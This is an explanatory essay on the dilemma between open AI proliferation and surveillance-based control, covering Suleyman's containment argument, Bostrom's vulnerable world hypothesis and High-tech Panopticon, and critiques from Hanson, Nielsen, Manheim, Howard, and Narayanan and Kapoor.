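# The dilemma between open AI proliferation and surveillance-based control

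## What the dilemma says

The dilemma between open proliferation and surveillance-based control is an argument that, as powerful artificial intelligence (AI) becomes cheap and common, societies face either catastrophe or dystopia. If everyone can have it, a few people will eventually use it to kill or ruin others on an enormous scale. If governments try to prevent all such misuse, they will have to watch their citizens so closely, and gather so much power, that the remedy will itself be a disaster.

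Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, probably did the most to make the argument known. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, calls the dilemma "the great meta-problem of the twenty-first century". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already given the worry its most rigorous form in 2019, as the vulnerable world hypothesis.

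Suleyman bases his case for the first horn on a seminar on technology risks he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than twenty years' experience showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers, machines that print DNA to order, was falling. A machine that fitted on a garage bench cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and anyone with graduate training in biology, or enough enthusiasm to learn it online, could use one. The professor thought that somebody could soon make a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature, and that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The others in the room did not want to believe this, and objected that such a disease would surely be hard to create and that somebody could surely secure the hardware. The fear is that AI could supply the training that most would-be attackers lack.

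The second horn of the dilemma is surveillance. To be certain that nobody was printing such a pathogen in a garage, officials would need to know who owned every synthesizer, what each one was making and who had ordered DNA by post. If AI models could replace a biology degree, officials would also need to know what everybody was asking them. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some countries to adopt this kind of surveillance out of fear of the worst cases, and to drift towards a global system with "everything and everyone being watched, all the time".

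### Open weights, compute and proliferation

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. Some developers keep this file on their own servers and only let customers send requests to the model. They can then refuse or record requests and block customers. Other developers release models with open weights, which means they publish the file. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or see what people do with it.

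Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, reports that the compute used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. It also reports that within three years of the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. So reaching the frontier takes more and more compute, while reaching any fixed level of ability takes less. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so Bremmer and Suleyman thought governments could do little by controlling chips once a model was trained.

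Proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more people, groups and states. It can happen when someone deliberately releases the capability, copies or steals it, or develops it independently. Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023. Such leaks are hard to undo because software is so cheap to reproduce. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) put the cost of one more copy at zero and concluded that a released model can and will be everywhere.

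### Suleyman's version

In the glossary of their book, Suleyman and Bhaskar define the dilemma as a rising probability that new technologies, "and even their absence", will bring catastrophe, dystopia or both. In the first chapter they make a stronger claim, that a powerful enough generation of technology will lead to catastrophe or dystopia sooner or later. This version leaves much less room for luck and good policy to prevent both outcomes.

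They see containment, which they define as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies", as humanity's way out. Suleyman (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book, extends this to every stage of development and deployment, and in some circumstances to stopping a technology from spreading at all, because inventors lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music.

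Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), recalled the Cold War use of "containment" for the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and its present use in nuclear power. Suleyman has since used the word more narrowly. In a January 2026 post, which NDTV Profit reported in *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* (2026), it meant setting enforceable limits on what an AI system can do by itself, which is engineering work inside a company. The dilemma concerns his broader 2023 sense, in which a whole society contains a technology.

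The book's third central term, the narrow path, refers to a possible balance between openness and closure that would contain the new technologies and avoid both catastrophe and dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar propose ten steps towards it, from technical safety measures to international treaties. They think the chances of staying on the path shrink over time, as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful and the risks add up.

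Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that four features make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain than steam engines or cars. Asymmetry means that cheap tools let a small group do disproportionate damage. Their example, as retold in SuperSummary's study guide, is the Ukrainian volunteers who fitted drones with small explosives in 2022 and helped force back a Russian column. Hyper-evolution means that the technologies improve faster than laws and institutions can adapt. Omni-use means that one system serves almost any purpose. *The AI power paradox* gives the example of software built to diagnose diseases that might also be able to create one. Autonomy means that systems pursue goals with little human oversight. Suleyman even speaks of AI systems "conducting their own R&D cycles", a phrase Mitcham and Fuchs quote in their review of the book. Falling costs magnify all four features, according to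 the reviewer for NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University.

Suleyman and Bhaskar give two reasons why humanity cannot escape the dilemma by declining to build such technologies. First, they argue that this will not happen, because the technologies are worth too much, commercially and strategically, for any state or company to give them up alone. Second, they argue that it would be a mistake even if it did happen. In their view, societies that stop developing technology have tended to be unstable and prone to collapse, because they gradually lose the capacity to solve their problems, which this century include climate change and ageing populations. Stagnation is thus a third danger beside the two horns of the dilemma, which is why the glossary definition mentions the "absence" of new technologies.

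Gardels argues in *Containing AI In Open Societies* that containment needs a government people regard as legitimate, but that in an open society the widely distributed technologies that need controlling also erode that legitimacy. The state would have to take on the hardest regulatory job in its history while losing the authority to do it.

### Harris's two axes

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, restated the dilemma as a graph in his April 2025 TED talk, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025). AI's power becomes more decentralized along one axis and more centralized along the other.

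Harris calls the decentralizing axis "Let It Rip". Developers publish their models, governments deregulate, every laboratory and every sixteen-year-old gets the latest systems, and developing countries train models on their own languages. Because no responsibility comes with this power, the probable result is chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, more hacking of critical infrastructure, and dangerous new biological capabilities for bad actors. He calls the centralizing axis "Lock It Down". Society regulates AI heavily and lets only a few trusted players build it, as it does with defence contractors. The probable result is dystopia, because wealth and power concentrate in a few companies or in a state that can use AI to watch everyone. Harris asks his listeners whom they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else.

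His chaos is broader and often milder than Suleyman's catastrophe, since it includes scams as well as engineered diseases, and his dystopia is at least as much about concentrated corporate power as about surveillance. His graph has no separate place for stagnation. His narrow path is a world in which power is "matched with responsibility at every level", and the first steps towards it include product liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. He adds that the whole picture assumes AI can be controlled, which he doubts. That worry is hard to place on the graph, because a model that nobody can control is dangerous whether one company has it or everyone does.

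Other writers pair the two dangers without calling them a dilemma. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists highly destructive technologies and power-concentrating mechanisms side by side among the "grand challenges" of rapid AI progress. Sebastian Mallaby prefers a trilemma, set out in an interview on the Council on Foreign Relations website, in which American policymakers have to encourage innovation, prevent a national security catastrophe and calm an anxious public at the same time.

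### The argument in five premises

The following reconstruction divides the argument into steps so that a reader can accept one and reject another. Neither Suleyman nor Harris sets it out this way.

1. As costs fall, AI capabilities spread to more and more people, groups and states.
2. At some level of capability, a few users among the many can cause mass harm, and sooner or later some of them will.
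3. Preventing this means denying people access to the capability or watching those who have it.
4. Doing either reliably enough takes surveillance and central power that amount to dystopia or lead to it.
5. Giving the technology up is also ruinous.

The conclusion is that every available option ends badly: letting AI spread ends in catastrophe (premises 1 and 2), controlling it ends in dystopia (premises 3 and 4), and giving it up ends in stagnation and collapse (premise 5).

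The phrase "a few users among the many" in premise 2 matters because a tiny risk per person becomes a large risk across enough people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people have a dangerous capability, and that each independently has a one in ten million chance per year of using it for mass murder. The chance that at least one person does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the individual chance and N is the number of people. This is about 63% for ten million people and above 99.9% for a hundred million. Someone can therefore accept premise 2 without thinking badly of people in general, as long as the number of users grows faster than the share of dangerous ones falls.

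The other phrase is "reliably enough" in premise 4. In the same example, to reduce the yearly risk to 1%, a government would have to stop about 99 in 100 attempts with ten million users, and about 999 in 1,000 with a hundred million. Society can tolerate many failures in ordinary policing because a single burglary does limited damage. The argument for far more intrusive control starts from harms so large that even one failure is too many.

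Premise 4 also contains two claims that people can accept separately. Surveillance on the necessary scale might be a dystopia in itself, however kindly the authorities use it. Or it might be tolerable at first and lead to dystopia later, when worse rulers inherit the system and citizens can no longer remove them. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a political order that is practically irreversible.

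### Where the five positions part

Preventive policing means monitoring people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before it happens. Its defenders accept most of the premises. They agree that capabilities spread, that a few users would do terrible harm, and that reliable prevention could require surveillance of a kind no free society has accepted. But they either reject the claim at the end of premise 4 that such a system must be or become a dystopia, or think the system is justified anyway when the alternative is the destruction of civilization.

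Defenders of openness and resilience reject premise 3. They think a society can prevent mass harm by hardening its targets, as well as by denying access or watching users. For example, it can repair vulnerable software before attackers find the holes, or develop vaccines faster than a disease spreads. Many of them also doubt premise 2, and think AI adds less to a small group's destructive power than that premise implies.

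A third camp wants to keep dangerous AI in few hands. Its members deny premise 4 on practical grounds. They argue that if a handful of firms make the necessary chips and train the strongest models, a government can deny access by supervising those firms, without monitoring the general population. They also qualify premise 1, since they believe governments can slow the spread enough to matter.

People who see concentrated control as the greater danger hold premise 4 most firmly. They either dispute premise 2 or argue that proliferation is the less dangerous horn, because humanity could recover from most of the harm that widely available AI might do but might never recover from a tyranny equipped with AI.

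Advocates of the narrow path accept that capabilities spread and that some users would do mass harm. They deny that premise 4 holds in general, arguing that controls can be strong enough to stop most disasters and still be accountable to courts, auditors and voters. They also loosen premise 3, because they count on defences to stop some of what the controls miss. None of the five positions involves giving up AI, so premise 5 is largely undisputed among them.

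## The case for preventive policing in a vulnerable world

The main argument for preventive policing comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has never drawn one, and Bostrom thinks this is luck, since nobody has chosen technologies with much care.

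### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had a bomb. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough.

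Szilard would have tried to keep the secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, which would have spread it further. The government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed students would have guessed at the reason until some of them got it right. Scientists abroad would have found it anyway. After a few cities had burned, voters might have supported confiscating all glass and batteries, though some people would have hidden theirs. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities lie in ruins, nobody uses electricity or glass, and the police execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make a bomb any more, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

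In 1933 nobody knew whether physics would allow nuclear weapons that were cheap to build. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

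### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will at some point gain capabilities that almost guarantee the devastation of civilization, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade, or anything equally bad. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% at most. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know how much damage would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

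The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even a crime that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments act from a wide range of motives. Most are self-interested to a substantial degree, but a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

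The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. A world that changed these features enough could contain a black ball and survive it.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The more damage one use does, the less easy the technology has to be. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. The professor at Suleyman's seminar was describing a Type-1 vulnerability, and most fears about AI proliferation are also about this type.

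A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, the means to devastate civilization and a reason to use them. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its enemy could not find its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have escaped mostly unharmed, and mutual fear might have been enough to start a war. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could take this form if the leading developer had to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

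In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the planet warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that would happen even to careful, well-coordinated people. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. A decade earlier, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

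### One person in a million

Surveillance matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the danger comes from a few unusual people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment could deter. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. To reach his threshold of killing 15% of the world's population, each would have to kill about 150,000 people, the population of a medium-sized city.

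If a single success were enough to kill billions, the police would have to stop all 8,000. To have a 99% chance of doing that, they could miss only about one attempt in 800,000, assuming that everyone tries once and that the attempts are independent. No police force comes close to that standard, which is why Bostrom writes of "extremely high reliability" rather than ordinary improvements in policing.

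The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, however. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so such people certainly exist, but two organizations are weak evidence of how many isolated individuals would do the same. The figure matters more for some weapons than for others. If the true share were one in a hundred million, about 80 people would remain, and each would have to kill 15 million to reach the threshold. Easy nukes might then no longer devastate civilization, but a pathogen that kills billions from one release still would.

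### Four routes to stability

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

Stopping technology altogether would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Differential technological development is a more selective approach. It means trying to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other risks. Even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order still matters, since a vaccine is more useful before the disease than after it. Bostrom would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build,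 and he would speed up better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Other writers have since built programmes around defensive technology. Bostrom supports the principle but doesn't think it is enough, because protecting against some weapons may always be much harder than attacking with them.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only modestly. Let R be the number of people in the residual and N the number of destroyers it takes to devastate civilization. Nobody knows N, so Bostrom treats it as about equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude, such as between 1 and 10 or between 10 and 100. In a Type-1 vulnerability, N is no larger than R, so halving the residual saves civilization only if N lies between R/2 and R. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, wide. If N could lie anywhere in a range of k orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 0.30/k, which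 is 5% for k = 6 and 10% for k = 3. This matches Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10%.

If the residual contains 8,000 people and N could be anywhere from 1 to 8,000, k is about 3.9, and halving the residual cuts the risk by about 8%. Even an implausibly successful programme that changed the minds of 99% of these people would remove only about half the risk.

Motives matter less for Type-2b vulnerabilities than for the others. If two governments fear each other's first strike, a friendlier attitude on either side helps a lot. If a dangerous technique at first needed special equipment, screening laboratory staff could gain a few years. But for Type-2b vulnerabilities, Bostrom suspects that half the world's people would take a harmful action that saved them less than 1% of their income. Making everybody twice as altruistic might raise that threshold to 2%, which would help only where the saving was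 between 1% and 2%.

More specific measures also have gaps. Censorship cannot stop other people from rediscovering an idea. Restricting materials fails when they are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind getting caught. That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom concludes that together they would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make further technological progress safe.

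This conclusion depends heavily on wanting a solution that works whatever the black ball turns out to be. People worried about a particular technology can look for controls specific to it, and Bostrom recommends starting with several of these. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could print DNA as a service, so that nobody needed their own machine. He warns only that such measures don't cover every scenario and may not last. The case for universal surveillance is therefore considerably weaker for any technology that depends on something scarce, and one of the main disagreements between the camps is whether dangerous AI is such a technology.

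### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches what very intensive preventive policing could look like and calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and software watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers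 of the other uses such a system could have.

He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion, or 1.2% of that year's world GDP of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was more than $130 trillion and the share was about 0.8%. The claim therefore held in 2019 only at purchasing power parity, which is the less suitable measure for cameras and chips that countries buy on world markets. Growth and inflation have since lowered the share at market rates to about 1%, if the price is still $140.

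The average of $140 per person is a large part of what someone in the poorest countries produces in a year. Richer countries would probably have to pay for monitoring there, since one unmonitored country could be enough for disaster. Bostrom expects the system to recover its cost by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. This is plausible if it works as he describes, but the system would then police far more than mass murder.

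False alarms might be manageable if the response is mild. Suppose the software wrongly flags each innocent person once in a thousand days. That makes 8 million false alarms a day, and if an officer can clear a hundred a day, 80,000 officers would be enough. Each person would have to explain themselves about once every three years. False alarms are harder to accept when the response is detention. Bostrom mentions that frightened states without universal monitoring might lock up anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after losing a few cities, the public might well accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, this would mean 800,000 innocent people in prison.

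Every state would have to take part, which would require global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that harbours pirates, even if it was otherwise well run. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could meet the need for global governance by imposing the system on everyone else in an emergency, although Bostrom does not say that this would be a good world to live in.

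Domestic surveillance does little about Type-2a vulnerabilities and might make them worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations, so governments with more control over their citizens could be more dangerous to each other.

### Building the system in advance

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to respond if we waited until somebody discovered a black ball. A laboratory might publish an apparently harmless result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. The warning could be only days or even hours, whereas building the High-tech Panopticon would take many years. International agreements are slower still. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

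He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. A later government would then only have to switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce this danger, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must approve the system's use and each official sees only the information the task requires. Cryptography might make such a system hard to abuse, though he admits that designers could make mistakes, people could subvert the project, and other states could copy the cameras without the safeguards.

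Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that governments may introduce surveillance later anyway. A government that starts in a panic after an attack will probably build something cruder and more dangerous than one that starts in a calm period. If so, a careful project could even lower the risk of totalitarianism. This argument works only if the careful system replaces one built in a panic. A frightened government might instead take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, and Bostrom gives no reason to think this less likely.

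### What the argument does not settle

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world government because he thinks people already know them, and he does not say whether either would be good on balance. He claims that the hypothesis provides one additional reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

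Let p be the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, r the amount by which a preventive policing system would lower the chance of devastation if it is true, and q the amount by which the system would raise the chance of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and we ignore the everyday harms of living under surveillance, the system is worth building when p × r is greater than q. With made-up values of 20% for p and 50 percentage points for r, the system would be worth building only if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than 10 percentage points. Bostrom argues mainly about p and r, while most of his critics think that q is large, or that r is small because the system would not work as planned. People who think permanent tyranny would be worse than a recoverable disaster would set a much stricter limit on q.

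### Whether small groups are becoming more destructive

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had not seen anyone produce a data series showing that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage, though many people in technology believe that guns, germs, planes and hacking have made this possible. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared historical weapons and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do, since the heavier weapons need large support teams.

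The best reply is that a discovery can suddenly end a flat trend. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there, and the inhabitants could collect centuries of reassuring data. Then someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, and the sand burns across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example doesn't need to be exact. It also answers the objection that an easy way to destroy the world would already have happened by accident. Scientists who understand what they are looking for can discover things that random processes would take billions of years to produce.

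Flat data are decent evidence against the idea that the danger rises steadily with each generation of tools, but much weaker evidence against the possibility of a sudden dangerous discovery. If no amount of peaceful history can count heavily against the vulnerable world hypothesis, though, it is hard to say how much liberty anyone should give up because of it. Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies and the settings in which they appear. He thinks knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can still make it more or less plausible. Policymakers should therefore probably give more weight to evidence about particular technologies than to the urn metaphor.

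Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. Unlikely scenarios that call for more government are hard to weigh against equally unlikely ones that call for less. A defender can answer that we should judge the Panopticon by extreme cases because it is meant for them. That answer would be more convincing if Bostrom did not also count on the system to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

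Finally, Hanson objects that Bostrom looks harder for overlooked benefits of stronger governance than for overlooked harms. This is a fair criticism of the main text, but Bostrom observes in his notes that rulers with great powers of surveillance might take more foolish risks with new technology, and that stronger global coordination could conceivably weaken policing within states.

### Whether surveillance could protect liberty

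Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but hesitates over the remedy. He calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis: even in the semi-anarchic condition, people are extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He held this view for most of his life without examining it, and suspects that many scientists still do. He thinks people are divided by whether they expect "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe.

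If such recipes exist, he would like to find a surveillance system that detects catastrophic threats and leaves people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provably" means with very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some institutional. Existing surveillance agencies face little oversight or competition, which encourages him because it suggests that designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German, and seems to have done much less harm with it.

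The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks. Apple cannot arrest anyone, and its customers can leave, while a system to prevent mass murder would need officers with the power to arrest and could not let anyone opt out. Nielsen says he has no design yet. Even if safeguards prevented all abuse by officials, a society could still lose much of its dissent, because people who know that someone may be watching tend to keep unpopular thoughts to themselves. Bostrom himself expects people to become more "blandly conventional" if everything they do is on the record.

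### A state strong enough to be the danger

Some critics argue that a global surveillance state would itself be likely to cause devastation. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people. A global surveillance state would have to stay in power to prevent devastation, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, and many people would surely dissent. If 15% of the world's population resisted and the regime killed them, the deaths would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation even if no one had invented a "black ball" technology.

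Such a state would also need dangerous technology. The Panopticon requires AI that watches all of humanity and can send armed police, and Bostrom suggests that a world authority could keep nuclear weapons as insurance against a breakout. The same critics doubt that the state would use its powers for the intended purpose. Governments could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels, but many continue because the subsidies benefit organized groups. A world government would face similar pressures and have no rival to show that another policy works better.

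Bostrom accepts that an AI police force could suppress any revolt and that robots could replace workers, which would remove two of the reasons rulers today do not kill large parts of their populations. But he adds that the same technology would weaken their motive, since they could hold power without killing anyone and would be rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living. This is a reasonable answer for rulers who want only power and comfort. It does not address rulers who kill for ideological reasons, and such a ruler has a long time to emerge under a regime that never falls. Critics who fear lock-in rely mainly on this point.

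A more modest defence is that Bostrom asks only for the ability to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. But a camera's hardware cannot limit its use to such acts. Whoever controls the software and the police decides which acts are suppressed, so the defence depends on how good the institutions behind structured transparency are.

The same critics propose faster technological progress as an alternative. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, such as a vaccine for an engineered disease, then drawing many balls quickly makes it more likely that the antidote arrives before the danger or soon after it, which would shorten every period of vulnerability. The argument works if antidotes exist and people can deploy them as quickly as they invent them. Bostrom denies that antidotes always exist. Faster research also does not necessarily shorten the time needed to build factories,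 vaccinate people and pass laws, so faster progress could leave less time to deploy each antidote.

### Collapse without a culprit

Preventive policing assumes that there is somebody to catch. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (*Futures*, 2020) describes how civilization could collapse without a malicious actor or a black ball. As white and grey ball technologies accumulate and come to depend on each other, the whole system becomes more fragile, until some shock almost certainly brings it down.

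His basic model is a system that needs all of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). A system with fifty parts that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year has about a 40% chance of failing that year. Real systems have backups, but companies save money by cutting them, and the backups often share weaknesses that the companies don't know about. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Each company bears only part of the cost of a general collapse, so each spends too little on preventing one.

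Manheim states the assumptions behind the argument. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, must keep trading robustness for efficiency, resources must not become so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, and weak points must remain hard to find. For a complete collapse, failures must also spread from one system to another, and people must be unable to return to simpler methods. The last condition seems the most doubtful, since a society in trouble may manage with worse tools for longer than expected. Manheim himself says computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to survive failures.

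If Manheim is right, watching people for signs of murderous intent would do nothing about this danger. Restricting technology, governing it globally and investing in resilience might help. This does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that policing and global governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities, and Manheim presents the two hypotheses as compatible. The companies in Manheim's account behave much like the polluters in a Type-2b vulnerability, for which Bostrom already prefers regulation to intensive surveillance. But Manheim's argument raises a problem for the High-tech Panopticon, which would be one of the largest and most tightly connected systems ever built. If people relied on it in place of other defences, a software fault could leave the whole world unprotected at once.

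## The case for openness and resilience

Manheim's worry about the whole world depending on one protective system is also a central complaint of people who favour openness. They would rather have many defences, run by many people, than a single barrier around dangerous AI. They aim for resilience, a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from misuse after a capability has spread. They expect the spread of AI to equip defenders as well as attackers, and think most attackers need more than a capable model.

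### Who gets the full model

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them.

Howard starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose tools. Just as nobody can build a computer that is useless to blackmailers, nobody can guarantee that a person with a full copy of a model won't do harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the full model away from almost everyone and let the public use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff still have the full model. They can retrain it for new purposes, study and change its weights, and use it to build its successor,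 so their lead over everyone else grows. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, Howard thinks a gap this large could destroy a society.

He also expects the rules to fail to keep models from ruthless people. Thieves can obtain a model's weights through bribery or blackmail. Training a model like GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million in 2023, which most governments and many large companies could afford. People able to pay for the full model or willing to steal it would then have it, while most of the independent experts who might have found ways to counter its misuse would have no access.

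To close these gaps, governments would have to control computers in people's homes. Gamers' graphics chips can also train AI models, and volunteers have pooled home computers for scientific projects such as Folding@home. Howard admits it would be difficult to organize a large training run this way. But he quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who studied how to build monitoring into AI chips and conceded that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing what citizens do on their personal computers. So Howard expects licensing to lead to the surveillance Suleyman fears without keeping AI from the people it was meant to stop.

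Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead. Anyone who caused harm with AI would be liable, and anyone who connected it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass an audit first. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers.

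The comparison with printers is persuasive, and Bostrom would also start with such controls. Howard is less convincing when he argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because it does nothing until somebody uses it. A developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back, and liability does not deter people who are prepared to die. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 below 1%. The case for waiting is much weaker for anyone who expects AGI sooner.

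### Defences where the harm is done

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the places where attackers try to do damage. Someone trying to break into a company might search social media for an employee who shares a lot of personal information, have a model write that person a friendly email, and use the password the employee gives away. Marketers also research people and write persuasive emails, so a model that sees only the request for an email cannot distinguish the two. A model that refused every request that might help a criminal would be useless to honest customers. Access to each user's private data would improve its judgement, but would also create a new target for thieves.

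Mail filters, browser warnings, staff training and limits on what a program may do all work without anyone knowing who or what wrote a malicious email. Security engineers developed these defenses over decades to protect against human attackers and can strengthen them against AI.

Phishing is a convenient example, though, because each attack does limited damage and defenders see so many that they can learn from their failures, whereas they might see only one engineered pandemic. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker with a chatbot's advice still has to obtain materials and equipment.

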